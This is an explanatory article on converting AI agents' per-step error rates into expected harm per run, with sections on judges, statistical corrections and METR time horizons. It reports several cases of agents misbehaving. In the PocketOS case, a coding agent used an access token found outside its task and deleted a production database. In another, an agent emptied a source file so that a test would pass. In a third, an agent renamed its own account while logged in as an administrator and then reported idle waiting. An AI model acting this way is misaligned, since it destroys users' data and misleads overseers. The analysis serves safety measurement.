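# Converting per-step error rates into harm rates over long AI agent runs

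## What counts as a step, an error and a harm

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or calling a web service, and reading the results. A long task can take hundreds of actions. Researchers often measure how frequently an agent gets a single action wrong, which is its per-step error rate. People who deploy an agent also need to know how much harm to expect from one run, or from a year of runs. They cannot get that figure from the error rate alone, because most errors harm nobody while a few do great damage. Converting error rates into harm rates draws on reliability engineering, data on how errors are caught and repaired, and estimates of how much harm the remaining errors do.

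### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, the test copy of the company's systems. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of what followed. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live production database, which was stored on that volume. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it carried authority over everything in the account.

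The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway then recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, reported that the customer was "back up with all their data", and Railway said the same by email for Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) quotes Crane's confirmation of 27 April and describes the restoration as apparently complete. PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee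 replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the same request deletes a volume immediately and permanently.

If the staging task had been an item in a benchmark that scores task success, the run would have scored zero. A run that found the right credentials but reported them in the wrong format would also have scored zero, and over a hundred items, either failure would lower the agent's score by one point. If the agent had repaired the credentials after the deletion, the run might even have passed, because a test that checked only staging would have detected no problem.

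### Runs, steps, reads and writes

A run, or trajectory, is one attempt at a task from the first step to the last. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, o_T, x_T, where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action and o is the result the agent observes. One action and its result make a step.

A read is a step that changes nothing outside the agent, such as opening a file. A write is a step that does change something outside it, such as editing a file, making a payment or sending a message. In Crane's account, the search for the token involved only reads, and one write caused all of the damage.

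Sending information out has to count as a write because it can't be undone, even when it leaves every file unchanged. An evaluation that only compares files before and after the run will miss a leaked password, for example. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files or exposed their contents. Overwriting and similar writes make up 44% of them, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. These are shares of what people reported, so they are weak evidence of how often agents do each thing.

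### Fault, error, failure and harm

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with when a system deserves trust, has long separated the cause of a problem from its consequences. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. The paper emphasizes that many errors never reach the outside of the system and so never cause a failure.

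In the PocketOS case, the agent's guess that the deletion would affect only staging was one fault, and the token's excessive permissions were another. The missing volume was the error. The failure came when the reservation software could no longer show a rental firm who had booked a car. Studies of agents use "error" a little more loosely. A per-step error rate counts the steps at which the agent does something wrong, and in practice the count includes both the wrong action and the wrong state it leaves behind.

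Whether an event counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Abdelwahab points out that the request carried valid credentials and that Railway's interface handled it as it had always handled such requests. The service worked as specified at that interface, but the result was a disaster one level up, at PocketOS.

Harm, the fourth category, is a loss to someone caused by an action's effect. Avižienis and colleagues rank failures by severity and define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. In their scheme harm results from a failure, but with agents one occurs without the other often enough that harm needs its own count. Harm can also remain after the damage to a system is repaired. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public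 incident monitor, lists the case as an incident because of direct harm to the company and its customers. The data was later recovered, but this did not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

Most commonly, an error causes no harm. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent, containing 120,801 actions, and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls, meaning calls based on something the model had made up. The harness, the software that carries out the model's calls, rejected 4,880 of them. A rejected call uses some time and tokens but changes nothing outside the agent.

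Harm can also occur in a run that completes its task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to append one file to another and renumber the lines, using a script that would not append the same text again if run twice. The agent prevented the repeat by emptying the source file. The merged file was correct and the task test passed, but the user had not asked for any change to the source. The loss is modest because the text survives in the merged file, but the same shortcut would be serious if other programs depended on the source file. The run could still be called a failure, because Avižienis and colleagues allow that a service can fail when its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. In an evaluation, though, the task test is the specification, and the run passed it.

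Most benchmarks are full of failed runs that harm nobody. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on question answering and programming tasks. Seventy-two ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer, and none changed a shared or third-party system. They attribute this to the test collections, which consist of sandboxed tasks, and do not take it as evidence that deployed agents are harmless.

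### From errors to expected harm

The expected harm of a run is the sum, over its steps, of the chance of an error at that step, times the chance that the error takes effect unrepaired, times the loss if it does:

H = Σ pₜ × uₜ × Lₜ, summed over the steps t = 1, …, T

Here pₜ is the chance that the run reaches step t and the agent errs there. Given such an error, uₜ is the chance that it takes effect before anyone repairs it, and Lₜ is the average loss in the cases where it does. The loss can be in money, hours of work or lost records. An analyst who wants a harm rate for one level of severity can set the loss to 1 for harms at that level and 0 for all others, and the sum becomes the expected number of such harms per run. (Whether to merge the levels into a single weighted score is a separate dispute.)

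Each factor needs its own kind of evidence:

- For pₜ, someone has to mark steps as right or wrong against a stated standard, preferably by type of action, since an agent may be careful with payments and careless with file names.
- For uₜ, one needs to know what the harness, the permissions and the confirmation prompts stop, how often the agent or a person notices the rest, and whether they notice in time.
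- For Lₜ, one needs an inventory of what each action can reach, and the cost to the people who must undo the effect or live with it. Agent logs seldom contain any of this.

The PocketOS case shows how little of this depends on the agent. If someone had deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, Railway would have kept it for 48 hours before erasing it. The API deleted it immediately. The mistake is the same in both cases, and only uₜ differs. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, which cut the expected harm from this kind of error for all its customers without changing any model. Because hosts can differ in safeguards like this one, a harm rate measured on one host does not carry over to another.

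Expected values add whether or not the events are independent, so the sum is correct even when errors cluster. Dependence does affect other quantities, such as the chance that a run contains no errors.

One easy mistake with the formula is to count a loss twice, once at the step where things went wrong and again at the step where the damage happened. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions, and annotators do not always agree on where such a chain begins. When Wang and colleagues had a language model trace 88 failures to their origin, in 37 of them it placed the origin earlier than the step human annotators had called decisive. Either convention works as long as each loss is assigned to only one step.

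The other mistake is to multiply averages. Suppose an invented run of 100 steps has an average error rate of 1%. Of those steps, 98 are harmless reads and two are writes that would each cause $1,000 of irreparable harm if they went wrong. If every step is equally likely to go wrong, the expected harm is 2 × 0.01 × $1,000, or $20. If the reads never go wrong and each write goes wrong half the time, the average error rate is still 1%, but the expected harm is $1,000. Published error rates are usually averages over all steps, so they would be the same for both agents.

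### Per step, per write, per run or per hour

An agent's error rate can vary widely depending on which actions count as steps. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were wrong. If they were the only errors, the error rate was about 2% across all actions but 100% across actions that changed something outside the agent.

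| Denominator | Amount in this run | Wrong writes |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 1 | 2 per run |
| Hour | 22 minutes | 5.5 per hour |
| Step | 98 | 2% |
| Step, leaving out the waiting | 17 | 12% |
| Write | 2 | 100% |

This agent looks 98% reliable per step, and would have looked even more reliable if it had waited twice as long. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. The length of a run therefore depends partly on the agent's errors, and dividing by it makes agents that flounder look more reliable than they are.

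In ordinary data too, the rate per run can be much higher than the rate per step. Hallucinated calls in *StateMirror* make up 8% of actions, or 2.2 per run. The sample has about four failed runs for every successful one, so neither figure describes typical use. For real coding work, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, about 59 per session. At that length, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 calls occurs about once in 170 sessions.

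Even "per action" is ambiguous, because a count of actions may or may not include malformed and rejected calls. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) includes them in its total but leaves them out when it calculates each action type's share. If the *StateMirror* total includes rejected calls, dropping them from both the hallucinated calls and the total leaves 4,715 hallucinated calls out of about 115,900, and the rate falls from 8% to 4%.

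The measured rate also depends on which runs are included. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and checked for writes that the user had not authorised. These occurred in 15.2% of all runs, 12.8% of runs that reached the user's goal, and 4.1% of those that did so on unambiguous tasks. Most of the drop comes from how the benchmark scores vague requests. It counts any write before a clarifying question as a violation and automatically treats the goal as reached. The 4.1% figure might suit a company whose staff write precise instructions, though few companies are like that. All three figures measure whether writes were authorised, and the benchmark does not estimate how much harm the unauthorised ones would have caused.

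The right denominator depends on the decision. Someone deciding which actions should need approval wants harm per write, for each type of write. Someone comparing two models on the same tasks wants harm per run, which a model cannot improve by adding idle steps. An insurer or operator needs harm per month of deployment, which rises with the number and speed of the agents even if each is as careful as before. Harm per run is harm per write times writes per run, and harm per month is harm per run times runs per month. These conversions fail if the writes in deployment differ from those in the test, as when an agent can delete only staging data in the test but can reach production in deployment.

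## Measuring how often an agent errs at a step

An estimate of expected harm starts with pₜ, the chance that the agent errs at step t. To measure it, an analyst decides what counts as a step or an error, labels the steps in a sample of runs, and calculates the error rate and its uncertainty.

### Choosing the unit and the standard

Tool calls are the easiest unit to count because the log already contains every one. Writes suit a harm estimate better, but a run may have only a few of them, so the analyst needs more runs. A subtask, such as verifying a customer's identity, counts as one unit however many calls it takes, but someone has to divide each run into subtasks.

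Measuring an error rate also requires a rule for counting errors. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four software experts mark the errors in 148 runs of web research and bug fixing. Their unit is the span, a log entry for one operation such as a model call or a tool call. The experts found 841 errors in 1,987 spans, or 42 per 100 spans. Only 575 spans (29%) contain any errors, because some contain several. Neither figure describes ordinary use, since the team gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints to provoke errors.

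Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, distinguish two standards for judging a step: whether it achieved its local goal, and whether the run could still succeed afterwards. In the PocketOS case, the search for an access token meets the second standard, because the agent could still have stopped and asked for help, but it fails a standard that forbids looking for credentials outside the task. An analyst who wants to estimate harm should include such limits on authority in the standard, because a step can help complete the task and still be one the user would never have allowed.

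Measuring an error rate also requires a rule for counting exploratory steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labels each step correct, neutral or incorrect. A neutral step is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that is down. In the paper's failed runs on GAIA, a set of hard research questions, 63% of steps were incorrect and another 10% were neutral. An analyst with only two labels could therefore report an error rate anywhere from 63% to 73%, depending on how they counted the neutral steps.

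### Programmatic checks

A program can check each call the agent makes against written rules, or compare the state the agent left with the state a correct run would have produced. It applies the same standard every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it only detects the kinds of errors its author anticipated.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applied eight rules to runs from a simulated customer-support desk, 100 of them correct and 300 with one planted fault each. The rules caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms. They missed every fault of the other two types, in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, or added an invented promise to its reply. A ninth rule, on the order of calls, caught all the skipped policy lookups. But when a language model controlled the agent, that rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original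 eight had passed. A rule strict enough to catch a fault may also flag harmless variations.

State checks have a different gap because they can't locate omissions, which don't happen at any single step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs from simulated airline and retail customer service. After each write, their program tested whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. Only 66 runs contained a write that made this impossible. In the other 530, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable. The 66 runs are the relevant ones for harm from wrong writes, but an analyst who also cares about omissions, such as refunds that never arrived, has to count those per run.

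### Human annotators

People can apply a standard that nobody has managed to turn into code, though they don't always agree on it. Fan and colleagues had two trained annotators label each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. The annotators could consult official solutions and labels from three language models. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. To check whether the models' labels had swayed them, the team had a separate group label 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels, and this group matched the original annotations on 84% of steps.

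Disagreement on a tenth of the steps is tolerable in this collection, where 32% to 65% of the steps in failed runs are incorrect, depending on the task set. It would be a serious problem for an agent that errs at 1% of steps, because disputed labels could outnumber real errors. At such low error rates, it makes sense for a second person to review every step the first marks wrong, plus a sample of the others.

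### Model judges

Labelling every step of thousands of runs is usually affordable only with a language model as the judge. Fan and colleagues compared the labels from 20 models with their human labels. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched 81.6% of the step labels but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The judges they examined most closely leaned towards calling steps correct, particularly neutral ones.

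To correct a measured error rate, the analyst needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of wrong steps it flags, and its specificity, the share of correct steps it passes. The judge's accuracy alone is not enough, because if an agent errs at 3% of steps, a judge that passes every step is 97% accurate.

On TRAIL, the best model in 2025 scored 11% for naming both the right span and the right type of error. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, report much higher scores for a framework built by their own company, Deepchecks. GPT-5.4 scored 15% on the web research runs and 1% on the bug fixing runs when it read each run in one go, but 62% and 64% within the framework, which judges each span separately. Much of the earlier weakness therefore came from giving the judge too much to read at once. However, these scores are the share of a judge's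 reported errors that were correct. They don't measure sensitivity, because a judge that reported one obvious error and missed fifty would score 100%.

Mohammadi's results show how much a judge's error rates depend on its instructions and on the faults in the test. A 14-billion-parameter model flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs when it saw only the customer's request and the final reply. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged none of them and caught 257 of the 300 planted faults. In a later session, this step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 such cases that arose naturally when a language model drove the agent. Sensitivity measured on planted faults may therefore be far too optimistic. Natural errors are scarce, however, and at an error rate of 1.3%, someone would have to label nearly 8,000 steps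 to collect 100 of them.

### Finding where an error began

Many studies start from failed runs and look for the one step that caused each failure, which judges find hard. In *CatchBench* (2026), eight of eleven models picked the human-labelled step in 33% to 45% of 126 failed runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the best method averaged 34% across several types of task. Even a high score may mean little. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data, mostly because omissions are by convention labelled near the end.

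Part of the difficulty is that annotators look for different things. In Who&When, a public collection of failed multi-agent runs, human labellers marked the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and looked for the origin, the earliest step at which something went wrong that led to the failure. In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through. The origin came before the decisive step in 37 of 88 runs, at the same step in 40, and after it in 11.

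When the origin came before the decisive step, a plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. When the origin came later, the agents had usually repaired the mistake labelled as decisive, and a different mistake made the run fail. The two labelling methods can therefore give different error rates for each type of action even if they find the same number of errors, because labelling by origin assigns a planning error to the plan, while labelling by decisive step assigns it to the action that carried out the plan.

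Anthropic's language model Claude traced these origins, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check its annotations. Its origins fell within one step of the human label in 66% of the shorter runs and 45% of the longer ones. Some disagreement is expected because the two labels are defined differently, but the 0.18 is provisional until people have annotated some of the same runs.

Some failures did not begin with an agent. A text search, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, showed that 26 of the 58 runs in the hand-crafted part of Who&When ended in a software crash after the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and for 21 of them, human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator.

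Counting one agent error per failed run gives 58 errors in this set. Leaving out the crashed runs gives 32, which may be too few because an agent can make a mistake before a crash. A better method is to count the errors in the steps up to the crash and record the crash separately. The crash still belongs in an estimate of harm, because a false answer can mislead a user whichever component produced it.

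### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags 3% of an agent's steps, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Some flags are real errors and some are false alarms, so if e is the true error rate, the flagged share f is

f = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for e gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

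e = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 1.3%

For 10,000 steps, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 103 | 25 | 128 |
| Correct steps | 197 | 9,675 | 9,872 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

About two thirds of the flags are false, even though the judge is right about 98% of correct steps, because there are so many more correct steps than wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With this judge, the raw share of flags is too high when the agent errs at fewer than about 9% of steps and too low when it errs at more. (They define sensitivity as the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, so the two terms trade places in their formulas.)

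The corrected figure is very sensitive to specificity. If the judge's specificity were 97%, false alarms could account for every flag and the estimate would be zero. At 99% it would be 2.5%. Lee and colleagues give a variance that includes the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. With errors as the class to be detected, it is

Var(e) ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − e)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + e² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

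Here se and sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of steps it labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and wrong steps that people labelled to test it. If the judge labels 10,000 steps and people label 500 correct and 100 wrong ones, the estimated error rate is 1.3% plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, which does not rule out zero. Over 90% of the variance comes from the 500 correct steps. Increasing their number to 3,000 narrows the margin to 0.8 points, so most of the labelling budget should go on correct steps. These margins are too narrow because they assume that all steps are independent.

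The formula also assumes that the judge performs as well on the new runs as on those that people labelled. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using one model's correction for another can reverse a comparison between them. The risk grows as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1, where the formula's denominator reaches zero. The judge's performance can also vary with run length. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis in which three judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. These verdicts were on whole runs rather than single steps, and length may not be the cause, but a correction based on short runs could fail on long ones.

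Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit, in which every item has a known chance of selection. In the example above, people might check all 300 flagged steps and a random tenth of the 9,700 that passed. If they confirm 103 of the flags and find 3 errors among the 970 others, each of those 3 counts as 10, giving an estimate of 133 errors, or 1.3%. This estimate is valid whatever the judge's sensitivity and specificity, though a bad judge makes the audit less efficient. In a simulated comparison of four agents, the standard correction was off by as much as 25 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts, while the audit's bias stayed below 0.3 points. I would make the audit the default whenever there is money for human labels.

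### Errors that cluster within runs

An agent's next step depends on what it has already done and read, so one wrong assumption can cause errors at thirty steps in a row. Those errors are closer to one independent observation than to thirty.

In a hypothetical test of 50 runs with 100 steps each, 150 of the 5,000 steps are wrong, an error rate of 3%. If the steps were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2.5% to 3.5%. But if all 150 errors came from five runs, with 30 in each, that interval would be much too narrow, because another sample of 50 runs might easily contain two such runs or eight.

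The bootstrap can account for this if it resamples whole runs:

1. Draw 50 runs at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every step of each run drawn, and divide the total number of errors by the total number of steps.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The interval for the clustered data is 0.6% to 5.4%, about five times as wide as before. Narrowing it much would take more runs, because judging more steps in the same 50 runs would hardly help.

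If a judge supplied the labels, the analyst should also resample the human-labelled runs and recalculate the correction in each repetition. Resampling individual runs is sometimes wrong, because attempts at the same task share its difficulties and tasks from the same code repository share its quirks. The analyst should then resample whole tasks or repositories, whichever were sampled independently. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 repositories with ten tasks each. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 19% of simulations, compared with 3.5% when the analysis grouped them by repository. Resampling can't show the uncertainty in the error rate when the sample contains no errors, because every repetition then gives zero.

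### First errors and all errors

The 3% in this example counts every wrong step. Another rate counts only the first error in each run and divides by the number of steps at which a first error could still have happened. Suppose each of the five bad runs goes wrong at step 71 and stays wrong to the end. The 45 clean runs contribute 4,500 steps and the five bad runs contribute 71 each, for a total of 4,855. Five first errors in 4,855 steps is a rate of about 0.1%, about a thirtieth of the rate for all errors.

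The first-error rate is an average of the hazard, which is the chance that a run goes wrong at a given step if it has not gone wrong before. Lin and colleagues note that multiplying the chances of getting through each step without a first error gives the exact share of error-free runs, however strongly the steps depend on one another. This does not work with the rate for all errors. Someone who took 3% as the chance of a new error at each of 100 steps would expect about 5% of runs to be error-free, when in fact 90% are.

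Labelling rules can introduce this gap into the data. Once a step is wrong, Fan and colleagues also label every later step that depends on it as wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. This makes labels more consistent, but the share of wrong steps then partly measures how long agents persist after a mistake. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in their collection, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. Their separate score for finding the first error avoids some of this distortion.

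An estimate of expected harm must count every error that can take effect, including those that follow from an earlier one. If an agent misreads a customer list and then sends five people the wrong invoice, all five may lose money, but a study that reports only first errors would record the misreading and miss the invoices. Reporting only the share of wrong steps would not show how many runs contained an error. If a study records the run, position and action type of every wrong step, along with any earlier error it depends on, an analyst can calculate both the rate of first errors and the share of wrong steps from the same labels.

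## Compounding when the error rate is constant

The simplest way to convert a per-step error rate into an error rate for a whole run is to assume that the hazard, the rate of first errors, is the same at every step. The hazard varies more than that in real agents, but the assumption gives a baseline simple enough to calculate by hand, and much of the argument about whether agents can handle long tasks depends on it.

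### The chance of an error-free run

Call the hazard p. A run gets through its first step without an error with probability 1 − p. Of the runs that do, a share 1 − p also get through the second, so after two steps (1 − p)² of all runs are still clean. After n steps the share is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. With a 1% error rate per step and 100 steps, the exact share of runs without an error is 36.6%, and the approximation gives 36.8%. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as the hazard is constant.

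| Error rate per step | Half of runs contain an error by step | Runs with an error within 100 steps | Runs with an error within 1,000 steps | Expected errors in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 63% | 99.996% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 9.5% | 63% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.001% | 69,315 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |

(The last column assumes that an agent is as likely to err after a first error as before it.)

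If a share q of n-step runs must be error-free, the per-step error rate p can be at most 1 − q^(1/n), or roughly −ln(q)/n. For 99% of 1,000-step runs to be error-free, p must be about 1 in 100,000. A rate that low is very hard to verify, because a judge that passes 98% of correct steps, like the one in the previous section's example, would wrongly flag the other 2%, which is about 2,000 times the error rate it is meant to detect.

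A good fit at one run length does not show that the hazard is constant. In the previous section's example of 50 runs, five runs went wrong at step 71, and the first-error rate was about 0.1%. With that rate, the formula gives 90% clean runs at step 100, which is correct. It also gives 95% at step 50, when every run was still clean. At step 1,000 it gives 36%, but there are no data for that length.

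### At least one error, or the expected number

The expected number of errors in a run is the per-step rate for all errors times the number of steps. A 1% rate over 100 steps gives an average of one error per run. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs have none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. When errors are rare, the expected number is close to the chance of at least one error. For example, if the expected number is 0.1, that chance is 9.5%.

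An analyst should use the expected number of errors when losses add up. If an agent sends invoices, the tenth wrong one costs somebody as much money as the first. The chance of at least one error is the better input when the loss can happen only once. PocketOS had one production database, so a second deletion request would have destroyed nothing more.

Suppose a run makes 1,000 writes, each with a 1% chance of an error, and a tenth of the errors take effect before anyone repairs them. The chance of harm is then 0.1% per write. If every harm costs $1,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per run. If only the first harm costs anything, the expected loss is $632, because the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. The sum in the first section covers both cases, as long as the loss L drops to zero after the first harm in the second case.

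The chance of at least one error never exceeds the expected number of errors, however much errors cluster. An analyst who has only the rate for all errors can therefore use the expected number as a cautious upper limit on that chance. The limit is useful as long as it is well below 1.

### METR's time horizons

For many agents, the available data are success rates on tasks of different lengths, with no error rate per step. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

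METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against human time and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

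A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Converting a horizon into a failure rate per step therefore also requires knowing how many steps the agent takes for each hour of human work.

### A half-life for success

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow from a constant hazard. Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does, and that length is the 50% horizon:

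S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the success rate on a task that takes a person time t, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Treating an hour-long task as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces gives the same success rate.

The horizon for any other success rate q is T₅₀ × ln(q)/ln(0.5):

- For 80% it is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, or about a third. Three stretches in a row at 80% each give 0.8³, or 51%.
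- For 90% it is about a seventh.
- For 99% it is about one sixty-ninth.
- For 99.9% it is about one 693rd, and each further nine divides the horizon by ten.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would also suggest that the agents of 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. The evidence was suggestive at best. Ord drew exponential curves, which have one adjustable number, over METR's data for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, which have two, but did not test the fit formally. Human success rates fell more slowly. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the data may mix strong and weak participants. Later evidence has counted against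 a strictly constant hazard for agents too, and Ord revised the proposal in 2026.

Ord's hazard is the rate at which an agent fails per minute of human work. It is neither a per-step error rate nor a rate of harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which means a hazard of about 1.2% per minute. If it took two steps for each minute of human work, it would fail at about 0.6% of steps, but it could make errors far more often and repair most of them. A failed task may also have caused no harm, because the agent may simply have left it unfinished.

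### Horizons in 2025 and now

The constant-hazard rule gives a quick check on METR's measurements. *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), relays METR's figures for GPT-5, and Ord's essay gives those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
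| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

The rule is roughly right for the first agent, but it greatly overestimates the length of task that the last can be trusted with. An operator who knew only the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 and applied the rule would have trusted it with tasks more than four times too long.

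Part of the gap may be noise. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the agent had solved nearly all the tasks, and that the human times for the longest ones were often guesses.

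METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and used longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task the best models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original paper. Faisal gives no success rate for the work-week figure. If it is a 50% horizon, which has been METR's headline measure, a constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

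The most recent figures at 80% are extrapolations, and they conflict with data from real use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and compared them with what OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside the two companies. At OpenAI, the real horizon at 80% was about 16 minutes, and the extrapolation was roughly nine hours, or 33 times longer. At Google, the real horizon was about nine minutes, and the extrapolation was roughly six hours, or 41 times longer.

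Real tasks are often vaguer than METR's, which would account for some of this difference. Impossible tasks can also greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length are impossible as written, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. The companies' figures are still better for estimating harm, because an agent given an impossible request can do damage while trying to fulfil it.

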